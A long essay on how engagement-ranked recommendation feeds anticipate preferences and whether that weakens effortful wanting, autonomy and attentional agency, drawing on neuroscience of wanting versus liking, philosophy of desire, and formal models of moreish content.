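# Effects of personalised recommendation systems on effortful wanting and user agency

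## How feeds anticipate preferences, and what effortful wanting means

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a person sees, usually by predicting how that person will respond to each one. These systems fill the feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and choose which films Netflix recommends and which songs Spotify suggests. Most are personalised, meaning that they use data about a person's past behaviour to choose what to show that person. Most are also designed to increase engagement, the industry's word for measured activity such as clicks, likes, shares and viewing time.

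Personalisation differs from customisation, in which users set their preferences by hand. Hutmacher and Appel (2023), in *The Psychology of Personalization in Digital Environments*, explain what is new about personalisation by comparing it with a printed newspaper. A reader can skip an article in the newspaper, but the article stays on the page. A personalised news site can leave out whatever she would probably have skipped, and she may never learn that it existed. The site can also predict what she would choose and show it to her before she looks for it.

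One worry about feeds that anticipate preferences is that they weaken the desire that makes people search, wait and work for things, leaving them apathetic and less in charge of their choices. Judging this strong claim about human motivation requires some knowledge of what the software predicts and a clearer idea of the kind of desire involved.

### How a feed is built

*How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) reconstructs the usual design of a recommender from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. A large platform selects items in four stages. In the moderation stage, automated filters remove or flag items that break the rules, generally the same items for every user. Candidate generation then reduces the remaining items, potentially millions, to about 500 that might interest this user. Where people mainly follow accounts,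 the candidates are mostly recent posts from those accounts. Elsewhere, a small model that needs little computing power selects them, and engineers sometimes train it to imitate the larger model used in the next stage, ranking. The larger model scores each candidate and sorts the list. Re-ranking then adjusts the list as a whole, because the ten highest-scoring posts might all be about one scandal. Instagram's Explore page, for instance, penalises successive posts from the same author.

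The code that X has published follows roughly this plan. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the 2025 release from the finished timeline back to its sources. They found that when a user opens the For You feed, the software gathers some 1,700 posts, a model predicts the probability of 15 kinds of engagement with each post, and a weighted sum of those predictions becomes the post's base score. In the notes to a later release, X (2026) describes a ranking model adapted from its chatbot Grok. The model learns what is relevant from the user's history of likes, replies and shares, without hand-designed features.

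Some companies are merging the stages. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) describes OneRec, built by the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou, as a single model that replaces the usual cascade of retrieval and ranking. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), Kuaishou tested it on feeds with 400 million daily users. On the main feed, the model alone raised time spent in the app by 0.01 per cent over the existing multi-stage system. When a second model selected among its outputs by predicted reward, the gain was 0.54 per cent. Kuaishou still judges the redesigned system by viewing and interaction.

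A feed can anticipate what users want without their asking for anything. Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) explains that most large platforms try to work out how people similar to a given user have engaged with posts similar to a given post, and that past behaviour is by far the most useful evidence of similarity. Someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years, at twenty seconds a video and skipping half of them, leaves a record of more than half a million videos. Search results have to relate to the words the user typed, but a feed has no query to answer. Narayanan notes that recommendation already drives more engagement than search does.

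### A worked score

Anticipation happens mostly in the ranking stage, and the arithmetic is simple. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical article on authenticity, reproduces a simplified formula from Thorburn and colleagues. The part that deals with engagement is:

Score = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time)

Here P(like) is the predicted probability that this user will like this item, and the other terms are defined the same way. The fuller version subtracts points for probable fake accounts, low-quality news and clickbait, so the score doesn't depend only on engagement. The company chooses the weights. Bekavac and Mayer mention a document, released with Twitter's code in 2023, that gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. X withheld the production values from its 2025 release, where all 30 weights are zero by default.

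Suppose a user has said that she wants to watch more lectures, and the system has one lecture and one short clip to place. The numbers that follow are invented. For the lecture, the model predicts a 0.10 chance of a like, 0.02 of a comment and 0.01 of a share, with 0.2 minutes of viewing. For the clip, the corresponding chances are 0.20, 0.01 and 0.02, with 0.5 minutes of viewing.

Lecture: (1 × 0.10) + (3 × 0.02) + (10 × 0.01) + (4 × 0.2) = 1.06

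Clip: (1 × 0.20) + (3 × 0.01) + (10 × 0.02) + (4 × 0.5) = 2.43

The clip ranks first. Viewing time accounts for most of both scores, and it is an average. The lecture's 0.2 minutes could mean that she watches for twenty minutes on one occasion in a hundred and swipes past on the other ninety-nine. If she stayed on three occasions in a hundred, the expected time would be 0.6 minutes, the lecture's score would rise to 2.66, and it would rank first. The formula scores lectures and clips alike by what she is likely to do when the item appears. It has no term for her statement that she wants lectures, or for any wish to be less drawn to clips, which philosophers call a second-order desire. Whatever she then watches is added to the data used for the next prediction, which creates a feedback loop.

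The invented probabilities are higher than real ones. Narayanan puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post below 1 per cent on most platforms and a little over 5 per cent on TikTok, because individual behaviour is hard to predict. A feed therefore anticipates someone's preferences by making many low-stakes guesses, most of them wrong, and relying on the user to swipe past the wrong ones.

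### Wanting, liking and effort

A high score means that the user will probably watch, but she may not enjoy it. There is experimental evidence that one can occur without the other.

Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe experiments that tested whether dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produces pleasure, as most neuroscientists believed in the 1980s. Berridge could test this in rats because they lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do. If dopamine produced pleasure, removing it should have dulled the response to sugar. Researchers destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in two reward-related regions of the rats' brains. The animals never again ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. Yet when an experimenter put a sweet solution into their mouths, they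 showed the normal signs of pleasure. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system instead, rats pursued food more eagerly but liked it no more than before.

Results in humans are consistent with this. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, gave normal ratings to sugar and to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes, even when they were apathetic about getting them. A person can therefore lose wanting, the drive to get something, and keep liking, the pleasure they take in it once they have it.

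Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, distinguishes two forms of wanting. One is a cue-triggered pull, which comes in short peaks when a signal of reward appears. The other is goal-directed wanting, which rests on memory and on expectations about what an action will bring. The two usually occur together, but one experiment separated them. Rats worked at a steady, low rate for a reward that no longer came, and made small bursts of extra effort whenever they heard a sound that had once predicted it. Injecting amphetamine into the nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain's reward circuitry, enlarged the bursts but did not change the rats' effort between them.

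On a phone, the obvious candidates for such a signal are a notification or the opening second of the next clip. The signal may attract people more strongly when the reward is unreliable. In studies that Robinson and Berridge review, a cue that led to a reward half the time attracted rats more strongly than one that led to it every time. A feed that often disappoints is a little like the unreliable cue, but this is only an analogy. The theory was originally about drugs, and the human evidence that Robinson and Berridge cite for extending it to behaviour concerns gambling, binge eating and compulsive sexual behaviour.

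"Effortful wanting" is a working label for wanting something enough to search, wait or work for it. Psychologists have no standard scale or task of that name. The closest laboratory tests measure how hard an animal or a person will work for a reward. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a 2015 review, describes rats that worked harder for food when researchers raised their dopamine and less hard when researchers blocked it.

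That result also makes the two kinds of wanting harder to tell apart, because dopamine supports both the willingness to work and the pull of a cue. Someone with an addiction may go to enormous trouble after seeing a reminder of the drug, so effort alone cannot show which kind of wanting is behind it. Effort without a cue is a better sign, as when a user remembers the lecture while her phone is in another room and goes to find it.

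### Apathy, sense of agency and autonomy

Clinicians define apathy more narrowly than the everyday sense of not caring. *The neurobiology of apathy in depression and neurocognitive impairment in older adults* sets out the 2018 definition, under which a patient's goal-directed activity must have been below its earlier level for at least four weeks. The decline must affect at least two of three areas: behaviour and thinking, emotion, and social interaction. In 2021, experts revised these areas to initiative, interest and emotional expression. *Distinguishing apathy from depression* explains that the 2021 criteria also require the patient to have a cognitive impairment or dementia.

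A healthy student who feels listless after a month of short videos cannot meet that last condition. Research on feeds therefore has to use a looser definition of apathy, as a lasting reduction in goal-directed activity and interest that shows up in questionnaires or in less willingness to exert effort for reward. One such questionnaire is the Apathy Motivation Index. The *Validation study of the apathy motivation index in French adults* describes apathy as a reduction in self-initiated goal-directed activity, and "self-initiated" matters because a feed takes over the initiating. The clinical definition still supplies two useful standards. It compares people with their own past, so a single survey that finds heavy users less motivated than light users has not shown a decline in anyone. It also requires the change to last, so one listless weekend does not count.

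The sense of agency differs from autonomy, though people often confuse them. A sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's own actions. Autonomy is acting on desires that one endorses on reflection and that did not form by bypassing one's judgement. A man can scroll through two hundred clips feeling entirely in control and afterwards disown the desire that kept him watching. He can also let a playlist choose his music, feel that he is controlling nothing, and still endorse that decision. Hutmacher and Appel report that news readers tend to feel a lack of agency and control when they learn that software has personalised their feed. Learning this does not change the feed, so the change in feeling cannot by itself show how autonomous those readers were before.

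In self-determination theory, the theory of motivation that Hutmacher and Appel use, autonomy is a need to organise and regulate one's own behaviour. A questionnaire with "autonomy" in its title may therefore measure something closer to a feeling of control than to reflective endorsement.

### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis that feeds weaken effortful wanting has three causal steps. Feeds anticipate what people want, which removes the need to search. People who search less get less practice at effortful wanting, that is, at holding a goal in mind and putting up with delay and failed attempts. This lack of practice then weakens their motivation in parts of life unrelated to the feed.

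Feeds clearly reduce search but do not eliminate it, because their guesses are often wrong. Swiping past a dull clip is still a kind of looking, though it takes almost no effort and requires no idea of what one is looking for.

Some theory supports the step from less search to less practice at wanting. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) propose a framework in which behaviour and preference shape each other, practice builds capability, and people come to prefer what they find easy. They count attention and willpower among the capabilities. On that view, a person who seldom searches gets worse at it, finds it harder and avoids it more. But the framework draws together separate findings, and nobody has tested the whole sequence on users of feeds. It also assumes that wanting resembles a skill. In Berridge's account, the pull of a reward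 depends on bodily need and cues, so food attracts a hungry animal more than a full one. Repetition also plays a part, but Berridge writes that repeated activation tends to narrow wanting onto a particular target. That would suggest that a person is more likely to become fixed on her feed than to stop wanting things in general.

The claim that personalised recommendations weaken motivation in other parts of life needs the strongest evidence, because it means that letting software choose one's videos makes one less willing to train for a race or write to a friend. Self-determination theory could explain such an effect without assuming that motivation weakens from lack of practice, since people whose basic psychological needs go unmet become less likely to act from their own interests and values. Hutmacher and Appel think personalisation can frustrate those needs, especially when users do not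 know what it filters out or why. They also think it can help meet them by removing irrelevant options and reducing choice overload.

There are four competing predictions about how feeds affect motivation. The first is general apathy, which the causal chain implies. The second is compulsion, in which cues trigger more wanting without any increase in liking, though the rest of a person's motivation could remain intact. The third is redirection, in which the user comes to want different things. For example, she might stop looking for lectures but, after watching a series of pottery clips, drive across the county to buy a second-hand kiln. The fourth is that feeds do no lasting harm, or do some good because people spend the effort they save on something else.

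| Prediction | Effort for goals outside the feed, with no feed cues present | Pull of feed cues | Liking for what the feed shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| General apathy | Falls for most goals | No rise | Little change |
| Compulsion | Little change | Rises | No rise |
| Redirection of desire | Falls for some goals, rises for others | May rise for new interests | May rise for new interests |
| No lasting harm, or a benefit | Unchanged or higher | No lasting rise | Unchanged or higher |

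Researchers cannot tell these apart by measuring hours of viewing, because a person could watch more under any of them. They could instead measure willingness to work for rewards unconnected with the feed, both with the phone out of sight and with feed cues present, and collect ratings of enjoyment alongside. They would need to offer several kinds of reward, because someone whose motivation had been redirected would look apathetic if tested only with a goal she had dropped. They would also need to assign people at random to a personalised or a non-personalised feed for at least four weeks, since a comparison with no feed would mix the effect of anticipation with the effect of screen time. The task would have to take the same time for everyone, because someone who watches for three hours a day has three fewer hours for everything else and may do less even if her motivation is undamaged.

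Asking people what they want would be easier but less reliable. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of the drug and another for salt water. The users said both were placebos and often insisted that they had tried the two equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

A trial's average result could also mislead. According to Robinson and Berridge, only 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted to it. If susceptibility to feeds varies even half as much, a trial could find almost no change in the typical user even if a minority changed a great deal.

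## Philosophical arguments that anticipation weakens desire

*Faith in the Algorithm, Part 2* (2009), a technical paper, argues for software that anticipates people's wants. It proposes that recommender systems could develop into "eudaemonic" systems, from the Greek word for a flourishing life. The most ambitious of these would meet a need before the person felt it. The paper calls this "pre-conate", meaning prior to any striving. But the systems' stated purpose is to give people satisfaction through deep engagement in the world, and it is hard to see how people could engage deeply with a need they never feel.

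Critics of this vision disagree about what it would damage. Some worry about the capacity to desire, some about whether people endorse the desires they act on, and some about control over attention. Their arguments combine value judgments with empirical claims about how software affects people, which only evidence can settle.

### Desire beyond its fulfilment

One argument attacks the assumption that the only good thing about a desire is getting what one desires:

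1. Desire has value beyond its fulfilment. (A claim about value.)
2. People keep the capacity to desire only if they often want things that they do not yet have. (Empirical.)
3. Systems that satisfy wants before people notice them leave few such occasions. (Empirical.)

Therefore such systems undermine the capacity to desire, and this loss matters however many wants they satisfy. If this is right, it is a problem for anyone who defends the systems by appealing to what users want, because the systems would be weakening the capacity that the defence relies on.

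Forrester (2024), in *The Desire Machine*, imagines minor brain surgery that makes a person want everything that actually happens. The patient never has an unsatisfied desire again, but she loses any motivation to change things and becomes lethargic. If well-being were simply a matter of having satisfied desires, everyone should have the operation, but Forrester thinks it is clear that nobody should.

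Forrester's explanation is that a desire can fit its object well or badly, as fear fits something dangerous but not something harmless. On this view, her well-being is the sum of her satisfied desires, each weighted by how well it fits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before the operation she has ten desires and satisfies four of them, each with a fit of 0.8. Her total is 4 × 0.8 = 3.2. Afterwards she satisfies all ten, but she now wants every injustice that occurs, and the average fit is 0.2. Her total falls to 10 × 0.2 = 2.0.

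Forrester's intuition implies that counting satisfied desires is not enough. But Forrester finds the missing value in what people want, not in the wait or the effort. A feed that instantly supplied lectures a user had good reason to want would do well by this standard. The thought experiment also reaches apathy by removing every unsatisfied desire at once, whereas a feed satisfies, at best, the desire for something to watch and leaves others, such as the desire for dinner or a better job, unsatisfied.

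The claim that people must often go without to keep wanting is harder to assess by reasoning alone. Appetites usually return after being satisfied, and someone who doesn't want lunch because she has just eaten can still get hungry later. The argument works only if anticipating people's wants causes a lasting loss of their capacity to want, and if feeds come to anticipate wants far better than they do now, when users ignore most of what they see.

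The ethicist Muriel Leuenberger argues in *AI 'can stunt the skills necessary for independent self-creation'* (2024) that choosing well takes skill, and that people who constantly use AI to find music, a career or a political candidate might eventually forget how to do it themselves. They would also miss the benefits of choices that suit them badly. For instance, moving to a city that makes someone unhappy could push her to take up a new hobby. Leuenberger accepts that designers could build recommenders to broaden people's horizons, but thinks that in practice they do not.

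The loss of skill is an empirical prediction, and even if correct, it concerns choosing more than wanting. A person who has forgotten how to look for new music may still long to hear some. Leuenberger's further objection does not depend on a loss of skill. It draws on the existentialist tradition, in which people create their identities by choosing, so someone who blindly follows AI gives up a responsibility even if it chooses well for her. This is a claim about how people ought to live, so experiments on recommendation feeds could not refute it.

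### Effort, meaning and interception

The philosopher Bernard Stiegler tied desire more closely to effort. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025), in *The Intercepted Self*, draw on Stiegler's view that meaning depends on desire and on the emotion and effort that people invest in things. The argument they take from it runs roughly as follows:

1. Things stay meaningful to people because people put effort and emotion into them. (Empirical.)
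2. Software that makes, chooses or plans things for people removes much of that effort. (Empirical.)

Therefore people who rely on such software will find it harder to keep a meaningful relationship with reality.

Schiller and colleagues focus mainly on AI assistants, which they say "intercept" people's initiatives by predicting what someone would do and doing it for her. At present, a person on her way to a meeting might check her calendar, search her email for the address, paste it into a map and plan the journey. An assistant with access to all of these could tell her when to leave. The designers want assistants to act within the user's expectations, so that she recognises each action as one she might have taken herself. Schiller and colleagues ask whether she can then fully own the action, and whether she will accept responsibility or blame the machine if it goes wrong. They also worry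 that an assistant that removes uncertainty will make it harder for her to see her future as open.

A feed leaves more for the user to do than an assistant does. It shows her a clip, which she still has to watch or swipe past, whereas an assistant might reply to her sister for her.

Skipping steps can also be a benefit. Schiller and colleagues acknowledge that attention is limited and that removing a step removes a chance to get distracted. The effort saved could go to ends that the person has chosen. Schiller and colleagues also retell a story from Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which the god Theuth offers writing to King Thamus as an elixir of memory. Thamus objects that people will come to depend on writing and will be reminded of things without remembering them. He was right about the dependence, but hardly anyone now thinks of writing as a threat, because it made possible much of what we call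 knowledge. Whether people who save effort by using feeds spend it on something they value or just on watching more clips is an empirical question.

The effort that remains after a recommendation also matters. A teacher who names the right novel saves a pupil weeks in the library, but the pupil still has to read it. Watching a recommended twenty-second clip takes almost no effort. If Stiegler is right, feeds of short clips should do more harm than recommendations of books or courses, even when both remove the same amount of searching.

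Meaning could also lead to effort, since people work hard at what they already care about. To show that effort creates meaning, an experimenter would have to choose at random who makes the effort, then measure how much each person values the result.

Schiller and colleagues describe two ways in which personal AI could affect preferences. It could keep feeding a person's existing tastes, making it harder for her to realise that she wants something different, or it could exploit changes in her tastes by steering them towards whatever keeps her engaged. Leuenberger fears the first and calls it the calcifying of identity. Tastes would stay the same in the first case and change in the second, so critics who accept either outcome as confirmation could never be proved wrong. A fair test would need a more specific prediction, such as that tastes move towards whatever the platform can most easily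 supply.

### Wanting to want

Another group of arguments concerns whose desires personalised feeds serve. They draw on the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drink, from second-order desires, such as wanting not to want one. The standard illustration is a pair of addicts who both feel compelled to take a drug and do so. The willing addict endorses the compulsion, so he acts on a desire he identifies with. The unwilling addict wishes to be free of it and is, in Frankfurt's words, a "passive bystander to the forces that move him".

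Brown uses this account to explain one part of authenticity, or being true to oneself. Brown's example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She wants to be a lawyer enough to turn up every day, but she does not endorse that desire, and what she truly wants is to paint. Applied to feeds, the argument is this:

1. People are true to themselves when they act on desires that they endorse. (A claim about value.)
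2. Feeds learn what to show mainly from behaviour. (Empirical.)
3. The same behaviour can come from desires that people endorse and from desires that they disown. (Empirical.)

Therefore feeds, by design, will often promote desires that their users disown.

The published ranking formulas and code leave little doubt that feeds learn mainly from behaviour. To show how little behaviour reveals, Brown draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that nobody can work out people's preferences just by watching what they choose. In Brown's own example, someone who sees a smoker light a cigarette cannot tell whether he is enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack. Brown then imagines a user who scrolls past one video and stops at another for twelve seconds. There are at least six explanations:

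- She enjoys videos like the one she watched and wants more of them.
- It caught her eye, but she has no preference between that kind of video and the kind she skipped.
- It caught her eye, but she thinks such videos are a waste of time and would rather see the kind she skipped.
- It caught her eye, but she thinks both kinds are a waste of time and would rather see something else.
- She was not watching at all, because her spouse had started talking to her.
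- She watched because she hated it, and wants no more like it.

A formula that scores videos by predicted viewing time treats all six alike.

More data would help with some of these cases. A spouse's interruptions are usually unrelated to what the video is about, so over thousands of views they should add about the same to every kind of video. But suppose a user reliably watches celebrity gossip and reliably regrets it. Each further view is more evidence that she will watch, but no evidence of whether she wants to be someone who does. A larger record can therefore increase the system's confidence in its predictions without making it any better at serving the desires she endorses. Experiments in which people limit their own screen time bear on how often people disown what they watch.

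Even if Brown is right, feeds do not necessarily weaken desire. Frankfurt's unwilling addict strongly wants the drug, and a user in the same position would fit the prediction of compulsion better than that of general apathy.

*Recommender Systems, Autonomy and User Engagement* (2023), which builds on Frankfurt and on a similar account by the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, comes closer to a claim about weakened desire. It raises the possibility that recommenders prevent people from forming second-order desires, because these systems rely on "a voyeuristic mode, rather than an active wanting". On this view, someone who watches a stream of items has no occasion to ask what she wants to want.

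This is hard to reconcile with Brown's complaint, because a feed cannot frustrate a user's second-order desires if it has stopped her from having any. Anyone who wishes she scrolled less has at least one. Feeds could still frustrate these desires in some people and prevent them in others, or do both to the same person in different parts of her life. A researcher could look for the difference by asking users, before and after some weeks on a feed, what they want and which of those wants they would rather not have.

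Frankfurt's account also overlooks how a person's desires formed. The patient in Forrester's thought experiment wants everything that actually happens, including having the desires she has, so by Frankfurt's standard nothing is wrong with her. Likewise, a feed that slowly led a user to approve of her own scrolling would turn an unwilling addict into a willing one and end the conflict between her desires. To object to that change, one has to consider how it came about as well as whether her desires now agree.

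### What people can learn from recommendations

Brown thinks the influence can be good, because authenticity also requires people to understand themselves, and they often need help with that. The unhappy lawyer might not realise that she wants to paint until a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in law. Brown argues that a feed can provide this kind of prompt.

Brown's main example is Hao, a bisexual man in his forties who has been married to a woman since his twenties. Hao notices that his feed contains a lot of material aimed at LGBTQ+ people, concludes that he behaves like other members of that community, and begins to want to explore his bisexuality. The BBC journalist Ellie House had a similar experience. She realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify offered her a playlist it called "sapphic".

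These cases are counterexamples to the claim that anticipation always weakens desire. In each, the feed came first and the person ended up wanting something more, in a part of life where swiping can't get people what they want. There are only two cases, one of them invented, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

A feed can also mislead users about themselves. Brown imagines Farah, who comes from a conservative Muslim family and thinks of herself as progressive. Her feed fills with material for conservative Muslim women. She infers that she must be behaving like one, and tries harder to surround herself with progressive friends and see less of her relatives. But the system may have chosen the material because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with a large Muslim population. Hao could be making the same mistake if he lives in the Castro, a San Francisco neighbourhood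 popular with LGBTQ+ people. Farah's new desire is strong and she works for it, but it rests on a false belief about herself, so effortful wanting does not guarantee autonomy. Brown concludes that recommenders should explain which similarities they used, because "users like you" could refer to people's behaviour or to their postcodes.

The philosopher Casey Doyle objects more generally to learning about one's own mind from algorithms. In Doyle's example, a wristband analyses its wearer's tone of voice and reports that she is angry. If she simply accepts this, Doyle argues, she relies on a generalisation about other people instead of making up her own mind. Brown replies that Hao and House used their feeds to raise questions that they then had to answer themselves, rather than simply accepting what they were shown. Learning from people like oneself is not generally irrational either. Someone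 deciding whether to have a child might sensibly ask how parenthood has turned out for people with similar lives and personalities.

One reply is that human advice has always shaped desire. People choose restaurants, books, careers and spouses on the recommendation of others, and few think this makes their desires less their own. This shows that outside influence is not bad in itself, but it is a weaker defence of feeds, because a person can question an adviser. Leuenberger imagines a friend who says that you would be a perfect match for his cousin Alex. You can consider whether he is drunk, how well he knows Alex, and whether he just wants to get rid of a boring relative. You can also ask him what he thinks you and Alex have in common. A feed usually does not explain its recommendations, and most users have no way to examine the company's reasons for them.

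Giving users more control would make feeds more like a trusted adviser, but Brown notes that a system serving only people's existing second-order desires could make it harder for them to form new ones. If House had told Spotify exactly what she wanted to hear, for example, she would probably never have asked for sapphic music. To address this, Brown proposes that the software show users the pattern it has found and prompt them to say whether they want more of the same.

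### Attention and nudging at scale

A more modest argument concerns attention. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents…*, define attentional agency as directing one's attention deliberately and in response to reasons. They argue as follows:

1. It is good for people to direct their attention in this way. (A claim about value.)
2. Feeds respond mostly to pauses, clicks and other fast reactions, and are hard to steer deliberately. (Empirical.)
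3. When deliberate control costs more effort, people exercise it less. (Empirical.)

Therefore heavy reliance on feeds weakens attentional agency, though it does not eliminate it.

Lazar and colleagues, like Brown, object to inferring what people want from what they do. They distinguish revealed preferences (the choices people make among the options they notice) from considered preferences (the choices they would make with adequate information, a wider range of options and enough self-control). For example, a user may hate how angry online debate has become and still click on the posts that make it angrier.

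This argument holds even without any loss of motivation, since a person could pursue her goals as hard as ever and still let a feed decide what she looks at for two hours a day. But it does depend on what the feed is compared with. Lazar and colleagues reject the obvious alternative, a chronological feed of posts from chosen accounts, partly because it demands too much attentional agency. As the number of accounts grows, the user has to sort through everything herself with crude tools such as muting reposts or keeping several lists, and this extra work does not always give her more control.

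Lazar and colleagues propose a recommender built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. It would keep a record of what it had already shown the user and a description of her preferences in ordinary language, which she could read and correct. It would then find candidate items and select the ones that matched the description. One version would act as an agent, searching research archives, specialist forums and several social networks and returning a single digest. The researchers list four technical problems: finding candidates without a platform's central store of data, keeping computing costs down, modelling preferences reliably, and resisting hidden instructions that outsiders plant in web pages to hijack the model.

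A recommender's training signal matters more than its underlying technology. X's Grok-based ranking model still learns from engagement, so it has the same limitation as older systems. A recommender that followed written goals would at least require users to say what they wanted.

Critics who worry about lost effort might still object to this design, because an agent that reads the web and returns a digest removes more searching than any feed does. Lazar and colleagues would count that as a gain if the user sets the goals, whereas someone persuaded by Stiegler could see it as another way of pre-empting the user's initiative. They disagree about whether people lose something when they stop searching, or only when they stop deciding what to search for.

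*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) describes a dilemma. Modern life confronts people with more decisions than they can handle, and if they refuse help from AI, they may lose agency, which Koralus defines as the ability to act effectively. If they accept it, they may lose autonomy to what Koralus calls "autocomplete for life", in which the priorities that determine where they end up are no longer their own.

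The model for this worry is the nudge, a change in how someone presents a choice that alters what people pick without removing any options. An employer who enrols staff in a pension unless they opt out is nudging them. The argument is that many nudges together can do what one cannot:

1. People govern themselves only if the priorities that guide their lives are largely their own. (A claim about value.)
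2. Nudges reliably change what people choose. (Empirical.)
3. AI can nudge people across a large share of their choices. (Empirical.)

Therefore nudging on the scale that AI permits threatens autonomy, even if each nudge is harmless and well meant.

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar and leading advocate of nudging, replies that nudges are inevitable because every choice has to be presented in some way. Koralus answers that the presentation need not have a designer. Nobody planned the layouts of old cities, and calling those layouts urban planning adds nothing. Many choices also turn out about the same however they are framed. Sunstein's reply is stronger for feeds than for cities, because a screen has to show something first and a programmer has to write the rule that selects it. But the fact that a feed needs some order does not justify ordering it by predicted engagement.

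Koralus also mentions evidence that nudges are weak. Some researchers argue that no evidence for their effectiveness remains after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results. This undercuts Sunstein, but it also undercuts Koralus's own alarm, because ineffective nudges would threaten no one, however many there were. Nudges with small effects could still matter in a feed. If a nudge changes one choice in a thousand, its effect on a pension form is trivial, but a person who scrolls past a thousand items a day would change one choice daily. These changes would add up if they all pushed in the same direction and would mostly cancel out if they did not. Experiments on pension forms cannot show which happens in a feed.

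One of Koralus's examples gives some support to the idea that practice matters. People tend to value a thing more highly once they own it, but this bias shrinks as they gain experience of trading. If practice at choosing makes people harder to sway, removing that practice could make them easier to sway. The example does not show that people who search less also have weaker desires.

Koralus proposes that AI ask Socratic questions to help people reach their own judgements. Users would still have to make an effort, which would go into deciding what they think. Answering such questions would probably be a poor way to relax after work.

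### Giving people what they want

*Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) argues that current recommenders cannot be justified on the grounds that they work out what people prefer and give it to them, which is designers' answer to all these critics. That defence assumes that people are better off when they get what they prefer, and that their choices reveal their preferences. Khosrowi and Beck reply that research on recommenders has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and relies on economic theories that decades of work in philosophy and the behavioural sciences have contradicted. They call for researchers to develop a theory of which preferences matter for welfare, and then to ask whether recommenders have any real information about those preferences.

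Their argument removes a justification for recommendation feeds but does not show that feeds harm users. A feed could improve people's evenings even without a sound theory behind it. The argument does mean, however, that a rise in clicks or viewing time is not by itself evidence that users are better off.

A theory of this kind would also have to cover cases in which the feed changes what people want. Forrester explains why changes of desire in general are hard to evaluate. Almost any change looks like a mistake if we judge it by the desires a person had beforehand, even a child's giving up the wish to be an astronaut. If we use her later desires instead, a change looks better the easier her new desires are to satisfy, so she should take up woodworking rather than long for Mars. By this second standard, a platform could improve its users' lives just by making them easier to please.

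## Formal models of how feeds change preferences

Several researchers have turned worries like these into mathematical models, which make it possible to see exactly what follows from a given set of assumptions about users. A model can show that a feed could harm the people who use it most, or make them easier to please. Whether real feeds do so has to be tested on real people, and these models rest mostly on theory and simulated users. None of them includes a person's willingness to exert effort, so they bear on compulsion and redirected desire but cannot show that feeds cause apathy.

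### More engagement, less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that aims only to make its users happy and has no interest in profit, but mistakenly judges their happiness by how long they stay. The paper compares platforms to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips. The guest who emptied it may love the chips, or may wish that the host would take the bowl away.

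Each user in the model has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen and, if the item appeals to it, moves straight on to the next. The deliberate self thinks ahead. It decides whether to open the feed at all, and it can close the feed whenever an item fails to hook the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the deliberate self's preferences as what the user really wants, which is a value judgment as much as a modelling choice. Four numbers describe a visit:

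- v is the average value of an item to the deliberate self while it still wants more.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could have done in the time one item takes.
- q, or "span", is the chance after each item that the deliberate self still wants more.
- p, or "moreishness", is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self.

At the start of a visit the user gets something out of each item. This lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each gives her a net gain of v − W. Eventually she has had enough, but she cannot leave until an item fails to hook her. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs her W, because she would rather be doing something else. Adding the two parts gives:

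Expected items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Moreishness lengthens the visit and reduces the benefit. With invented values of v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the worthwhile part of the visit lasts five items and brings a benefit of 10.

| Moreishness (p) | Items watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
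| 10/11 (about 0.91) | 15 | 0 |
| Above 10/11 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

If a platform gradually made its content more moreish, visits would triple in length and then stop, because the user's deliberate self foresees that opening the feed would leave her worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the level that produces the most engagement leaves the user with no benefit. This result fits the familiar case of a very heavy user who suddenly deletes her account. But it depends on the user's foresight, because someone who underestimated how hard it would be to stop would keep opening the feed even when it left her worse off.

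Longer visits can also be a good sign. If the platform raised q to 0.9 and its content had no moreishness, she would watch ten items on average and gain 20. If it left q at 0.8 and raised p to 5/6, she would still average ten items but gain only 5. A little moreishness may even benefit her if the content that hooks people also tends to be better. For example, if v equals 3 + 0.8p, her net benefit rises from 10 at p = 0 to 11 at p = 0.5, then falls.

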